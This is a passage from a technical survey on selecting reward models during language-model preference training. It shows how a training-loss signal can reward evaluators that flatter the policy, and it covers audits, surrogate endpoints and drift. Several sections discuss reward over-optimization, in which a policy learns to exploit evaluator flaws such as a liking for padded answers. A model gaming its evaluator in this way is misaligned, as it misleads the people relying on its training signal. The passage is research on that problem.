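These rules adjust to the current policy, whereas LASeR and BayesianRouter accumulate a record over the whole run. *RHyVE* (2026) explains why this matters for reward functions written by a language model. A function that works well late in training may be too sparse to teach a weak policy anything, so an early trial can rank two candidates in the wrong order for later use, even if the selector tallies the results carefully. *RARE* (2026), which revises rubrics during training, avoided this problem when it tested one revision. It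 copied the policy at the moment of the change and trained one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new, on the same data in the same order. The new rubric gave better results at all three points tested, and since both copies began as the same policy, earlier drift can't explain the difference. Neither LASeR nor BayesianRouter includes such a comparison in its experiments.

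## What the selector is rewarded for

LASeR and BayesianRouter both use the negative of the policy's training loss as the selector reward, so an evaluator gets credit when the loss on the batch it labelled is low. This is convenient because training already computes the loss and the reward requires no human labels. But neither method checks during training whether the evaluator's labels were right.

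### What a low loss measures

Take one prompt $x$ and two answers, A and B. Let $m$ be how far the policy has shifted toward A, relative to B, since the reference model:

$$m=\log\frac{p(A\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(B\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

If the evaluator prefers A, the DPO loss on this pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$. If it prefers B, the loss is $\log(1+e^{\beta m})$, which is larger by $\beta m$. Neither expression depends on which answer is really better. The loss is lower when the evaluator prefers the answer that the policy has already shifted toward.

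Nguyen and colleagues read a low loss more favourably, as a sign that the evaluator's feedback helped the policy sharpen its rankings. They describe a low loss as a large gap between the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, but this leaves out the reference model. If a policy has always preferred A and hasn't changed since the reference model, then $m=0$ and the loss is 0.693 whichever answer the evaluator prefers. The DPO loss therefore measures how well the evaluator's verdict agrees with what the policy has learned since the reference model. LASeR replaces its reference model after every pass, which returns $m$ to zero, whereas BayesianRouter keeps the starting policy as its reference, so the shifts accumulate over the whole run.

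On reasoning tasks, the second term in LASeR's loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the preferred answer, computed without a reference model. It is low whenever the evaluator picks answers to which the policy already assigns high probability, whether that probability rose recently in training or was high from the start.

An evaluator that agrees with the policy can therefore receive a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose $\beta=1$, as in BayesianRouter, and the policy has shifted by one unit on each of ten pairs, toward the better answer on six and toward the worse one on four. The loss is 0.31 for a verdict that agrees with the shift and 1.31 for one that disagrees.

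| Evaluator | Agrees with the policy's shift | Correct verdicts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 10 of 10 | 6 | 0.31 |
| Always correct | 6 of 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Mostly wrong | 6 of 10 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Coin toss | 5 of 10 | 5 | 0.81 |

The mostly wrong evaluator agrees with all four of the policy's mistakes and two of its six good shifts. The correct evaluator scores lower on those four mistakes, where the policy most needs correcting.

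The signal still carries some information. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which the policy has shifted toward the better answer, and let $a$ be an evaluator's accuracy. If the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's, it agrees with the policy's shift with probability

$$qa+(1-q)(1-a)$$

This agreement rate rises with $a$ whenever $q$ is above one half. So the training loss ranks evaluators correctly on average if training is mostly going the right way and no evaluator shares the policy's mistakes. The gap between evaluators widens as $q$ rises. At $q=0.9$, a perfect evaluator agrees with the policy 90% of the time and an 80% accurate one agrees 74% of the time. At $q=0.6$ the figures are 60% and 56%, and a selector would need many batches to detect the difference.

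Shared mistakes are the more serious problem, because more data doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues warn that language models tend to prefer their own answers when they act as judges, so the bandit could spuriously favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy. They also point out that a policy which has already had supervised training has some ability to tell good answers from bad. On RewardBench, they found that the differences in log-probability between good and bad answers were centred near zero and leaned slightly toward the good ones. That suggests the policy's existing preferences are right only somewhat more often than not, which makes them a weak basis for judging reward models.

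It also matters whether the selector is rewarded for a low loss or for a fall in the loss. Nguyen and colleagues at one point describe the reward as "how much the LLM's loss decreased from using the selected RM", although their formulas use the loss itself. The two would favour different evaluators, because DPO makes larger updates on pairs that the policy ranks against the label. Suppose that one update on a pair with $m=1$ moves the margin by half of the weight that DPO gives the pair. The loss then falls from 0.31 to 0.28 if the evaluator agreed with the policy, and from 1.31 to 1.06 if it disagreed. Rewarding the fall would give the evaluator that disagreed about seven times as much credit, while rewarding a low loss would favour the one that agreed. Rewarding the fall would also favour an evaluator that wrongly contradicts the policy, so it doesn't test correctness either.

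Both methods rescale the loss before passing it to the selector. LASeR compares each batch's reward with those of all earlier batches. A reward below the 20th percentile counts as 0, one above the 80th counts as 1, and those in between are scaled linearly. Wu and Lu first subtract each pair's loss from the average loss of its batch, which removes the effect of a whole batch being easy or hard. Within a batch, the selector still gets a higher reward for choosing a reward model that agrees with the policy.

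### The defence of the training loss

Wu and Lu concede that the loss might favour "easy" reward models that agree with a flawed policy, but they give two reasons for using it anyway.

Their main argument is that a poor reward model can't keep its loss low for long. A model that favours short answers, for example, can do so only on a narrow range of answers. Thompson sampling keeps trying other reward models, whose labels move the policy out of that range, and the poor model's loss then spikes.

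This depends on how the policy changes. The policy trains on the flatterer's labels, so if the flatterer labels many pairs, the policy learns to write and prefer short answers. Its changes from the reference model then agree more with the flatterer's labels, which lowers the flatterer's loss. The other reward models can reverse this only if they label enough pairs, but the selector gives them fewer as the flatterer's loss falls. If a reward model shares the policy's habits because both come from the same base model, its agreement with the policy may not be limited to a narrow range.

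The selector also has to respond to the spike if it comes. Rescaling limits how much a single bad result can count, because every loss in the worst fifth becomes 0, even one ten times the usual size. BayesianRouter, like LASeR, also weights old and new results equally, so a reward model with 500 good results needs a long run of bad ones before its average drops much.

Wu and Lu also argue that good reward models push the policy in consistent directions, which gives lower and steadier losses than the contradictory labels of a bad one. They cite earlier work for this, and it fits the noise experiments, where LASeR lost little accuracy. But consistency only distinguishes signal from noise, and a consistent signal can still be wrong. A rule that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent and easy for a policy to learn, while a careful evaluator that prefers a long proof for one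 prompt and a one-line reply for another may look less consistent.

Wu and Lu add that the selector treats its rewards as a time series, and so learns to favour stable guidance over short-term agreement. The update equations don't do this. For a given set of contexts and selector rewards, the regression returns the same estimate whatever order they arrive in, and a steady reward of 0.5 counts the same as alternating zeros and ones in the same contexts. Their remaining defence is their report that, in their experiments, the selector found specialized reward models and did not settle on "yes-man" models.

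### True accuracy as the selector reward

If the training loss is a poor measure of correctness, a selector rewarded using the correct answers should do better. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the reasoning tasks, where the final answers are known. They replaced the training loss with a score for each pair: +1 if the evaluator preferred a right answer to a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if both answers were right or both were wrong.

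With the accuracy-based selector, the policy's average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 73.87, compared with 76.32 when the selector used the training loss. (The paper gives the second average as 76.24, but the three scores beside it average 76.32.) The accuracy-based selector did worse on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and its average was also below the 74.74 from random choice.

Nguyen and colleagues report this without explaining it. Ties are one likely cause. If a policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two independent answers are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, and on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, every pair is a tie. A batch's reward then depends heavily on which questions it contains. Checking only the final answer also misses the quality of the reasoning. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so a blind guess earns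 full marks half the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the policy learned anything from the pair. A low loss doesn't show that either, since the loss is lowest where the policy already agrees with the evaluator.

None of this explains a result below random choice, because a selector that learned nothing but kept mixing reward models should match random choice. It would do worse if it settled on one reward model. The four reward models used alone average 73.62, close to the 73.87 observed, so the accuracy reward may have been noisy enough for LinUCB to settle on an arbitrary model, as Wu and Lu saw in their own runs. This is an inference, since the comparison gives only final accuracies, not the selector's choices.

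The 2.45-point gap is well above the variation between seeds that Nguyen and colleagues measured for LASeR, although they don't report repeated runs of the accuracy version. The gap is good evidence that this particular reward worked badly, but it provides little evidence about whether the training loss identifies correct evaluators. Testing that requires checking the evaluators' labels one by one.

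### A replay with human labels

Wu and Lu made that check in their replay, on the same 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs they had used to test the offline router. The selector chose a reward model for each pair, the reward model labelled it, and the policy trained on that label. Wu and Lu then counted how often the label was right. Because they had left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong, a perfect selector would score 100%.

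| Method | Correct labels (%) | AlpacaEval-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 50.00 | 67.63 |
| Worst single reward model | 77.61 | 53.05 | 67.17 |
| Random choice for each pair | 84.48 | 53.55 | 67.25 |
| LASeR | 85.54 | 55.20 | 67.40 |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.64 | 55.66 | 67.40 |
| BayesianRouter, no offline prior | 85.68 | 55.78 | 67.78 |
| Best single reward model | 87.65 | 56.14 | 68.16 |
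| BayesianRouter, offline router only | 87.92 | 56.72 | 68.39 |
| BayesianRouter, complete | 88.23 | 57.63 | 68.76 |

The two selectors that relied on the training loss alone, LASeR and BayesianRouter without its offline prior, beat random choice by 1.1 and 1.2 points, or about 31 and 35 more correct labels out of 2,939. Always using the best reward model would have given about 58 more correct labels than the better of the two. The training loss was therefore a useful but weak guide to which reward model to choose. The run lasted only about 46 batches, if each held 64 pairs as in the main experiments, and the selectors might have learned more in a longer one.

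With the offline prior, adding the training loss raised label accuracy from 87.92% to 88.23%, or about nine more correct labels. More accurate labels produced better policies, and four of the methods with the least accurate labels left the policy worse at GSM8K than it had been at the start.

Another comparison by Wu and Lu suggests why the signal was weak. They computed the loss each of the four reward models would have produced on the same pair, then gave the chosen model a reward of 1 if its loss was no higher than the average of the four, and 0 otherwise. Without any offline prior, this raised the share of correct labels from 85.68% to 87.72%, matching the best single reward model. Comparing the chosen model with a random sample of three gave 87.38%.

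This version still rewards agreement with the policy. A pair has only two possible labels, so the chosen model earns 0 only when it goes against the policy's shift and another model doesn't. The strong result here fits the calculation above, because the policy was training on mostly correct labels, which should put $q$ well over one half. The improvement suggests that much of the trouble with the ordinary reward came from comparing reward models on different pairs, some easier than others. Fixing this required running all four reward models on every pair, which selecting one at a time is meant to avoid.

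The replay used answers that other models had written beforehand, which limits everything that follows. The policy and its training losses changed during the run, but the answers did not, so the policy's changes could not affect each reward model's accuracy on the remaining pairs. In real training, the policy's newer answers may be harder for one reward model to judge than for another. For the same reason, the replay can't test the claim that a flatterer loses its advantage once the policy has changed.

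### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s is a well-known warning against trusting one. Some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles after a heart attack, and researchers wanted to know whether suppressing these beats would reduce sudden deaths. As *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes, they assigned patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, and the trial found increased mortality.

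A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, shows the pattern. In this trial, described in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, Cowley and colleagues assigned 48 patients to lorcainide and 47 to a placebo. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients available for a heart recording had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 patients on lorcainide and 1 on placebo had died. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, which was correct as a claim about the surrogate.

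The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. A test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, then

$$\Pr(T\mid S,Z)=\Pr(T\mid S)$$

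Prentice stated the main condition for rates of failure over time, but the idea is the same. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. If fewer arrhythmias normally mean fewer deaths, arrhythmia reduction fails the main condition for lorcainide, because the drug reduced arrhythmias while deaths rose. The drug must then have affected survival in some other way.

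In reward-model selection, $Z$ is the evaluator, $S$ the training loss and $T$ the correctness of its labels. The ten-pair example fails Prentice's condition because the two evaluators have the same average loss, 0.71, although the first judges all ten pairs correctly and the second only two. Whether real reward models fail it as badly is an open question, which data like Wu and Lu's could help answer. Each replayed pair had a chosen reward model, a training loss and a human label, so an analyst could group pairs with similar losses and check whether correctness still depended on which reward model labelled them. Wu and Lu report each reward model's overall accuracy but not this comparison.

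It is harder to establish that a surrogate passes such a test than that it fails. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* examined whether survival without disease progression at two or three years could stand in for overall survival at five. It found no significant further effect of treatment either among patients whose disease had progressed or among those whose disease had not, and concluded that the condition was satisfied. But a trial with too few patients can also miss an effect that remains.

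A surrogate's usefulness also depends on who is being treated. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* compared survival in two groups of patients whose arrhythmias began above the ventricles, one treated with flecainide and the other from a research clinic. It found no significant difference over six years and concluded that CAST's result does not extend to such patients. By analogy, evidence that the training loss tracks label quality for one policy may not apply to another, or to the same policy a thousand batches later.

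### Bandits with biased judges and human audits

Several papers from 2026 study bandit algorithms that receive a possibly biased score after every choice and can occasionally get the ground truth, which takes more resources to obtain. In reward-model selection, the score would be the training loss and the ground truth would be an *audit label*, a trusted judgement of which answer is better.

In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of automated scoring can replace audits if the scores' bias may differ between options. Suppose a language-model judge gives two chatbots the same average score. It may be scoring the first accurately and overrating the second, or the reverse. The scores look identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only scores chooses the first chatbot equally often in both, and in at least one case it is wrong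 half the time or more. In a simulation with four options whose biases differed, selection by scores alone never found the best one. Ao and colleagues call such a procedure "confidently wrong" because more scores narrow its error bars around the wrong value.

Audits can mislead too if they go mainly to cases that look doubtful. Suppose that a judge is unsure about half of the answers and overrates them by 0.1, and is confident about the other half and overrates them by 0.3. Its average error is 0.2. If auditors check 50% of the unsure cases and 5% of the confident ones, the average error among audited answers is about 0.12, however many answers they audit. Ao and colleagues correct for this by weighting each audit by the inverse of its probability:

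$$\hat\theta_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\left[F_i+\frac{A_i}{\rho_i}(Y_i-F_i)\right]$$

The sum runs over the $n_k$ uses of option $k$. $F_i$ is the judge's score, $Y_i$ the audit label, $\rho_i$ the probability of an audit, and $A_i$ is 1 if the case was audited and 0 if not. In the example, each audited confident case counts twenty times and each unsure one twice, which brings the estimate back to 0.2 on average. Exp3 gives rare picks more weight in the same way, and in both methods the large weights make the estimates noisier. The correction works only if every kind of case has some chance of being audited.

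In simulations, Ao and colleagues cut total cost by about half, compared with auditing at a uniform rate, by aiming audits at cases where the judge's errors varied most. On real tasks, the results depended on how far apart the options were. With a 10% audit rate, the method found the best of three ways to classify customer-support tickets in all 40 trials; the best option led by 0.17. In a comparison of six language models on MT-Bench, it identified GPT-4 as the best in only 32% of 40 trials, and in 45% when it audited half the cases. The correction removes bias, but detecting small differences between options still takes a lot of data.

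A good judge reduces the number of audits needed, but the conclusion is valid even with a poor one. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by making its judges worse. It shifted all their scores in one direction, raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and made every judge fail together on about 8% of cases. The error guarantees held each time because they depend on the random choice of what to audit. The audit labels don't have to be perfect either. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) assumes only that an audit reveals an evaluator's reliability better than a coin toss would, though weaker audits mean that more are needed.

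Agreement among several judges is a poor substitute. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger language-model judges were less biased than weaker ones, but one of the strongest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Adding more judges to a jury helped little because their errors overlapped. In Wu and Lu's replay, the majority vote was right less often than the best single reward model.

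Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, come closest to a selector reward that an audit could anchor. Their bandit observes a surrogate after each choice and then decides whether to pay for the true outcome, with a budget of $B$ audits over $T$ rounds. It audits more often where its candidate rules for choosing would make different choices, and where the true outcome remains uncertain after the surrogate. The surrogate guides the spending, but the bandit's learning stays tied to the true outcome through the same kind of inverse weighting. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret with $K$ options and $N$ candidate rules is at most of order

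$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\left(1+\sqrt{T/B}\right)$$

Auditing one round in a hundred makes the factor in brackets 11, compared with 2 for auditing every round. Used this way, the training loss would help determine which pairs to send to a person, and the person's verdict would determine which evaluator gets credit.

The number of audits needed depends on how small a difference in accuracy the audits must detect. With the accuracies from Wu and Lu's replay, and simple random audits of different pairs for each reward model, about 110 audits per model would put the gap between the best and the worst at twice its standard error. By the same standard, separating the best from the second best, at 87.65% and 85.88%, would take about 2,900 audits per model. A modest number of audits could therefore catch a bad reward model but could not rank several good ones. Having correct answers is also not enough by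 itself, as LASeR's accuracy experiment showed, because the selector's reward built from them must not depend mainly on which questions are in the batch.

Correcting for when and where the selector used each evaluator would not reduce this problem. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) separates the two kinds of error in a related task, choosing language models for a company's workloads. Running models on randomly chosen requests removes the bias that arises when one model has received easier work, but not the judge's own bias, because randomization determines which requests the judge scores, not how it scores them. On a production log that held both a proxy score and the real outcome, the paper's method reduced the value lost to wrong choices by only about 11%.

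These bandit methods also assume that the environment does not change over time. Ao and colleagues draw every case from one fixed distribution, and in Lee and Kosorok's model the expected outcome of a choice in a given context never changes. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows the proxy score to improve as the bandit uses it, but requires a known limit on the score's error, keeps the true values fixed and excludes drift over time. In a training run the policy changes, so an early audit label describes an evaluator's accuracy on answers that the policy may no longer write.

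## What changes as the policy trains

Four things change during a training run with several evaluators: the answers, each evaluator's accuracy on them, the general level of the selector reward, and the representation the selector uses to choose. These changes have different causes, but the selector's record mixes them together.

### Four kinds of change

The policy's answers change most visibly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems for 100 steps. After training with one evaluator, the average length of its solutions to a set of test problems rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens, and the share that reached the length limit rose from 4.3% to 9.7%. An evaluator introduced late in such a run has to judge longer solutions, and more unfinished ones, than one used at the start.

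Accuracy can then change even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose that evaluator 1 is right on 90% of pairs with short answers and 70% of pairs with long ones, while evaluator 2 is right on 82% of both. When a fifth of the pairs are long, evaluator 1 is right 86% of the time and is better. Once three fifths are long, its accuracy is 78% and evaluator 2 is better.

The selector reward also has a general level, which moves for all reward models together. Because LASeR resets its reference model at every pass, the DPO part of the loss starts each pass high for every reward model and falls as the policy trains. On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues found that the rescaled selector rewards settled only after six to eight of the ten passes. Changes in the level can cause *time-trend bias*, a false difference between reward models used at different times. BayesianRouter subtracts the batch average,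 which removes the level but not changes in spread. The extra loss for contradicting the policy is $\beta m$, so the same disagreement adds six times as much loss once the policy's shift $m$ has grown from 0.5 to 3. Wu and Lu acknowledge that the scale may drift, so they also rescale the rewards.

The fourth change affects LASeR in particular, because its context vectors come from the policy. The stored statistics $A_k$ and $\boldsymbol{b}_k$ therefore add up vectors from many versions of the policy as if one model had produced them.

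A two-dimensional case shows what can go wrong. Suppose the policy at first represents mathematics prompts as (1, 0) and writing prompts as (0, 1). The selector has learned the weights (0.6, 0.2) for reward model 1 and (0.3, 0.6) for reward model 2, so it predicts selector rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 on mathematics and prefers reward model 1. Further training then turns the vector for the same mathematics prompts to (0.6, 0.8). The predictions become 0.52 and 0.66, and the selector switches to reward model 2, although neither reward model has become better or worse at mathematics. (Merely stretching or shrinking all the vectors would do no harm, because it changes every LinUCB score by the same factor.)

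Nguyen and colleagues don't report how far the vectors turned, but one of their experiments gives indirect evidence. They trained a selector on WildChat, froze it, and used it to train a fresh policy on the reasoning tasks. The selector had learned from one policy's vectors as that policy trained, and was now applied to the vectors of a new policy. Average accuracy was 76.24, against 76.32 for the ordinary method. Either the vectors hadn't turned far enough to matter, or the context contributed little on these tasks. The second explanation is at least as likely, because Exp3 ignores the context and did equally well.

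BayesianRouter avoids the problem because its separate encoder stays fixed during the run, so the same prompt and answers always give the same vector. When the policy starts to write differently, the new answers produce different vectors, and the selector's estimates for them are less certain. The separate encoder takes some time to run, which is why Wu and Lu found LASeR marginally faster.

### Evidence on evaluators' accuracy

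A reward model can lose accuracy in two ways as the policy trains. The new answers may be unlike those the reward model learned from, or the policy may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns of both, since the shift in answers can leave scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. The resulting pattern is usually called *over-optimization*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the true objective first improving and then getting worse while the policy is still optimizing a stand-in for it.

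The standard way to study this goes back to Gao and colleagues in 2022. Researchers train a smaller reward model to imitate a large "gold" one, which stands in for human raters. They then train a policy against the smaller model and use the gold model to measure how good the policy's answers are.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more human labels on the original answers don't cure the problem. Let $\ell_i(r)$ be the average error of reward model $r$ on answers from the policy at update $i$. Let $r_1$ be the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers, and $r_i$ the one that best fits the answers at update $i$. Then

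$$\ell_i(r_1)\ \ge\ \ell_i(r_i)$$

and the two sides are generally equal only at the first update. The gap remains even with unlimited data, provided that no reward model of the chosen type can represent human preferences exactly. Suppose that people like longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, and that a reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the starting policy never writes more than 150 words, "longer is better" fits its answers perfectly, and a million extra labels will confirm it. The rule then becomes wrong as soon as the policy passes 200 words.

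Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write each of two answers, that pair counts a hundred times as much. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so they retrain once per stage of many updates. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this produced better policies than standard training or DPO. It would complicate matters for a selector, because after each retraining its record would be of a reward model that is no longer in the pool.

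Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new labels instead. In each of four rounds, they used a gold model to label new answers from the latest policy, trained a new reward model, and optimized the policy against it. The reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, especially when trained on the labels from all rounds so far. Improvements shrank after the third round for most methods, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth with every design.

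Leaderboards provide only indirect evidence, since they measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked how well their benchmark predicts two uses of a reward model. In the first, a fixed policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. In the second, they trained the same policy by reinforcement learning against 17 of the reward models. For this use, the benchmark identified only the weak reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers barely helped. The top scorers that failed were built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different kinds of prompts.

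The benchmark thus ranked reward models well for a fixed policy but poorly for one in training. This doesn't prove that the reward models became less accurate during training, because Malik and colleagues measured the policies and didn't track the accuracy of the scores. They also report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. Their result complicates the worry that a selector will wrongly favour reward models related to the policy, since in these experiments those models also trained better policies.

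An older comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Nguyen and colleagues used that leaderboard to choose both LASeR's pool and the "best" single reward model they compared LASeR with.

The most direct measurement shows no decline. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a language model with 26 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They calibrated this evaluator on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it. During training they checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against the answer key, without using the results to train the policy. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers for all 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to fool the evaluator, the average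 reward would have risen to the true share and then exceeded it.

The same evaluator did worse on harder problems. In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The evaluator gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time, down from 95.6% in the first run. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout training. The loss of accuracy came from the harder problems, with no sign that the policy was increasingly exploiting the evaluator. A curriculum that moved from ordinary problems to hard ones could therefore make a cautious evaluator overconfident without any reward hacking.

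These results are from single runs, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the evaluator. Their evaluator was about fifteen times the size of the policy it judged, and training was short. Wolf and colleagues used reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, smaller than their 410-million-parameter policy, and each round had 6,000 steps. A small evaluator may be easier to exploit over long training than a large one over short training, but neither paper varied these factors enough to separate their effects. LASeR falls between the two in relative size, since its reward models are about as large as its policy. Three of the four reward models in BayesianRouter's pool have three billion parameters or fewer.

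A selector's best choice can change only if some evaluators lose accuracy faster than others. If all of them lost five points, their ranking would stay the same. None of these experiments measured several evaluators' accuracy on one policy's answers as that policy changed.

### Exogenous and endogenous drift

*Exogenous drift* is change that would have happened whatever the selector chose. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes it in systems that send each user's request to one of several language models. Providers update their models without notice and change their prices, regardless of any single customer's choices. For example, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-4o by roughly half in 2024. In reward-model selection, exogenous drift could come from an outside company updating a judge in the pool, or from a training schedule that puts hard prompts last.

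*Endogenous drift* is the part of the drift that the selector's earlier choices cause. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained several copies of the same policy on the same prompts in the same order, changing only the reward. One reward was the calibrated evaluator, and another came from the same underlying language model, but its verdicts were read from next-word probabilities, as is usual. The two trained policies had similar accuracy on the test problems (76.8% and 75.5%, a difference within the noise), but the first policy's solutions averaged 1,056 tokens and the second's 856. On harder competition problems, 62% of the first policy's solutions hit the length limit, against 37% of the second's. An evaluator that took over at step 100 would therefore score quite different answers depending on which reward had been used until then.

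Training accuracy rose and fell together across these runs because some batches were harder than others, and that part of the change was exogenous. Accuracy also climbed similarly under all three informative rewards, including the answer key, but from about step 20 it was 2 to 5 points lower under random rewards. The choice between an informative reward and a random one therefore caused endogenous drift in accuracy, while the choice among informative rewards mainly affected how the policy wrote.

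Endogenous drift can be abrupt. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimizing a flawed reward can make a policy jump to a qualitatively different style of behaviour. If so, one early choice of evaluator could matter more than many later ones.

Most drift in clinical trials is exogenous, because the later patients would have come whichever treatment the first hundred received. But protecting early participants in a vaccine trial can reduce infections among later ones, and doctors may hold patients back if they expect the allocation to shift toward a promising treatment. Trialists can often treat such effects as small. In reward-model selection, however, the purpose of choosing an evaluator is to change the policy. A test that assumes later outcomes would have been the same under other allocations is therefore harder to justify here than in most trials.

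### Two selectors with the same evaluators

A small example shows how far endogenous drift can go. A policy can answer each prompt concisely or with padding, and at first it does each half the time. The concise answer is always better. A careful evaluator always prefers it, while a second evaluator always prefers the padded answer. Let $m$ be the policy's shift toward padding since the start, set $\beta=1$, and suppose that every batch moves $m$ by one unit toward the style marked as preferred in its labels. The selector uses the DPO loss measured after the policy has trained on the batch.

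Two selectors try each evaluator once, then always use the one with the lower average loss. They differ only in which evaluator they happen to try first.

| Batch | First selector: evaluator | $m$ | Loss | Second selector: evaluator | $m$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | −1 | 0.31 | Padding | +1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Padding | 0 | 0.69 | Careful | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Careful | −1 | 0.31 | Padding | +1 | 0.31 |
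| 4 | Careful | −2 | 0.13 | Padding | +2 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Careful | −3 | 0.05 | Padding | +3 | 0.05 |
| 6 | Careful | −4 | 0.02 | Padding | +4 | 0.02 |

After six batches, the first policy pads 2% of its answers and the second pads 98%. Each selector's preferred evaluator has an average loss of 0.16, and its rejected evaluator has a loss of 0.69. The two records are identical except for the evaluators' names, so they can't show which policy is bad.

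The example exaggerates the speed, because in real DPO training the steps get smaller as $m$ grows, and a selector that randomizes would still give the rejected evaluator some batches. But recovery is also harder in real training, because the policy writes the answers that go into the pairs. At the start, half of all pairs contain one padded and one concise answer, and the careful evaluator can correct the policy on those. Once the policy pads 98% of the time, only about 3.5% of pairs contain one of each. Replacing the reference model, as LASeR does after each pass, would return $m$ to zero, but the policy would still pad and the selector would keep its record.

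Wolf and colleagues saw something similar over repeated rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust, but policies built on earlier ones often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even with a new reward model.

### Which bandit problem is this?

Bandit theory has several models for rewards that change. In a *restless* bandit, an arm's average reward changes over time whether or not the algorithm uses that arm, while in a *rested* bandit it changes only with use. A *rotting* arm gets worse, usually with each use, and a *rising* arm gets better. The proxy scores that Lu and colleagues study improve with use and follow a rested model. Lu and colleagues also mention *graph-triggered* bandits, in which using one arm can change the rewards of related arms.

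| Type | The average reward depends on | Example in reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Restless | The round | A judge that its provider updates |
| Rested | How often the selector has used this arm | A judge that learns from audits of its own labels |
| Rotting | Use or time, and it falls | An evaluator whose flaws the policy learns to exploit |
| Rising | Use or time, and it grows | An evaluator that the policy learns to agree with |
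| Graph-triggered | Use of this arm and related ones | Two evaluators that share a liking for long answers |

An evaluator whose flaws the policy exploits more with every use looks like a rested, rotting arm. That description makes three predictions.

An evaluator's accuracy should fall with use. The experiments on over-optimization support this for some evaluators, but Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment suggests that others can stay accurate for at least a hundred steps.

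The description also wrongly implies that the padding evaluator's accuracy stays the same while the selector uses other evaluators. If the careful evaluator takes over, padding becomes rare, so the padding evaluator's flaw affects fewer pairs and its accuracy recovers while it is idle. If a third evaluator that also favors length takes over instead, the padding evaluator's accuracy keeps falling while it is idle. A graph-triggered bandit can represent such links, but someone would have to know in advance which evaluators share which flaws.

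The third prediction is that selector reward falls along with accuracy, but when the training loss is the signal, reward can rise as accuracy falls. In the second selector's run, the padding evaluator's loss fell from 0.31 to 0.02 while all its labels were wrong. An evaluator can therefore be a rotting arm by accuracy but a rising arm by selector reward, so a bandit algorithm designed for rotting arms wouldn't help, because the rewards it receives would show no decline.

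The general case is easier to write down than to solve. A restless arm has an average reward $\mu_k(i)$ that depends on the round, and a rested arm has $\mu_k(n_k)$, which depends on its own number of uses. In a training run the average is

$$\mu_k(a_1,a_2,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

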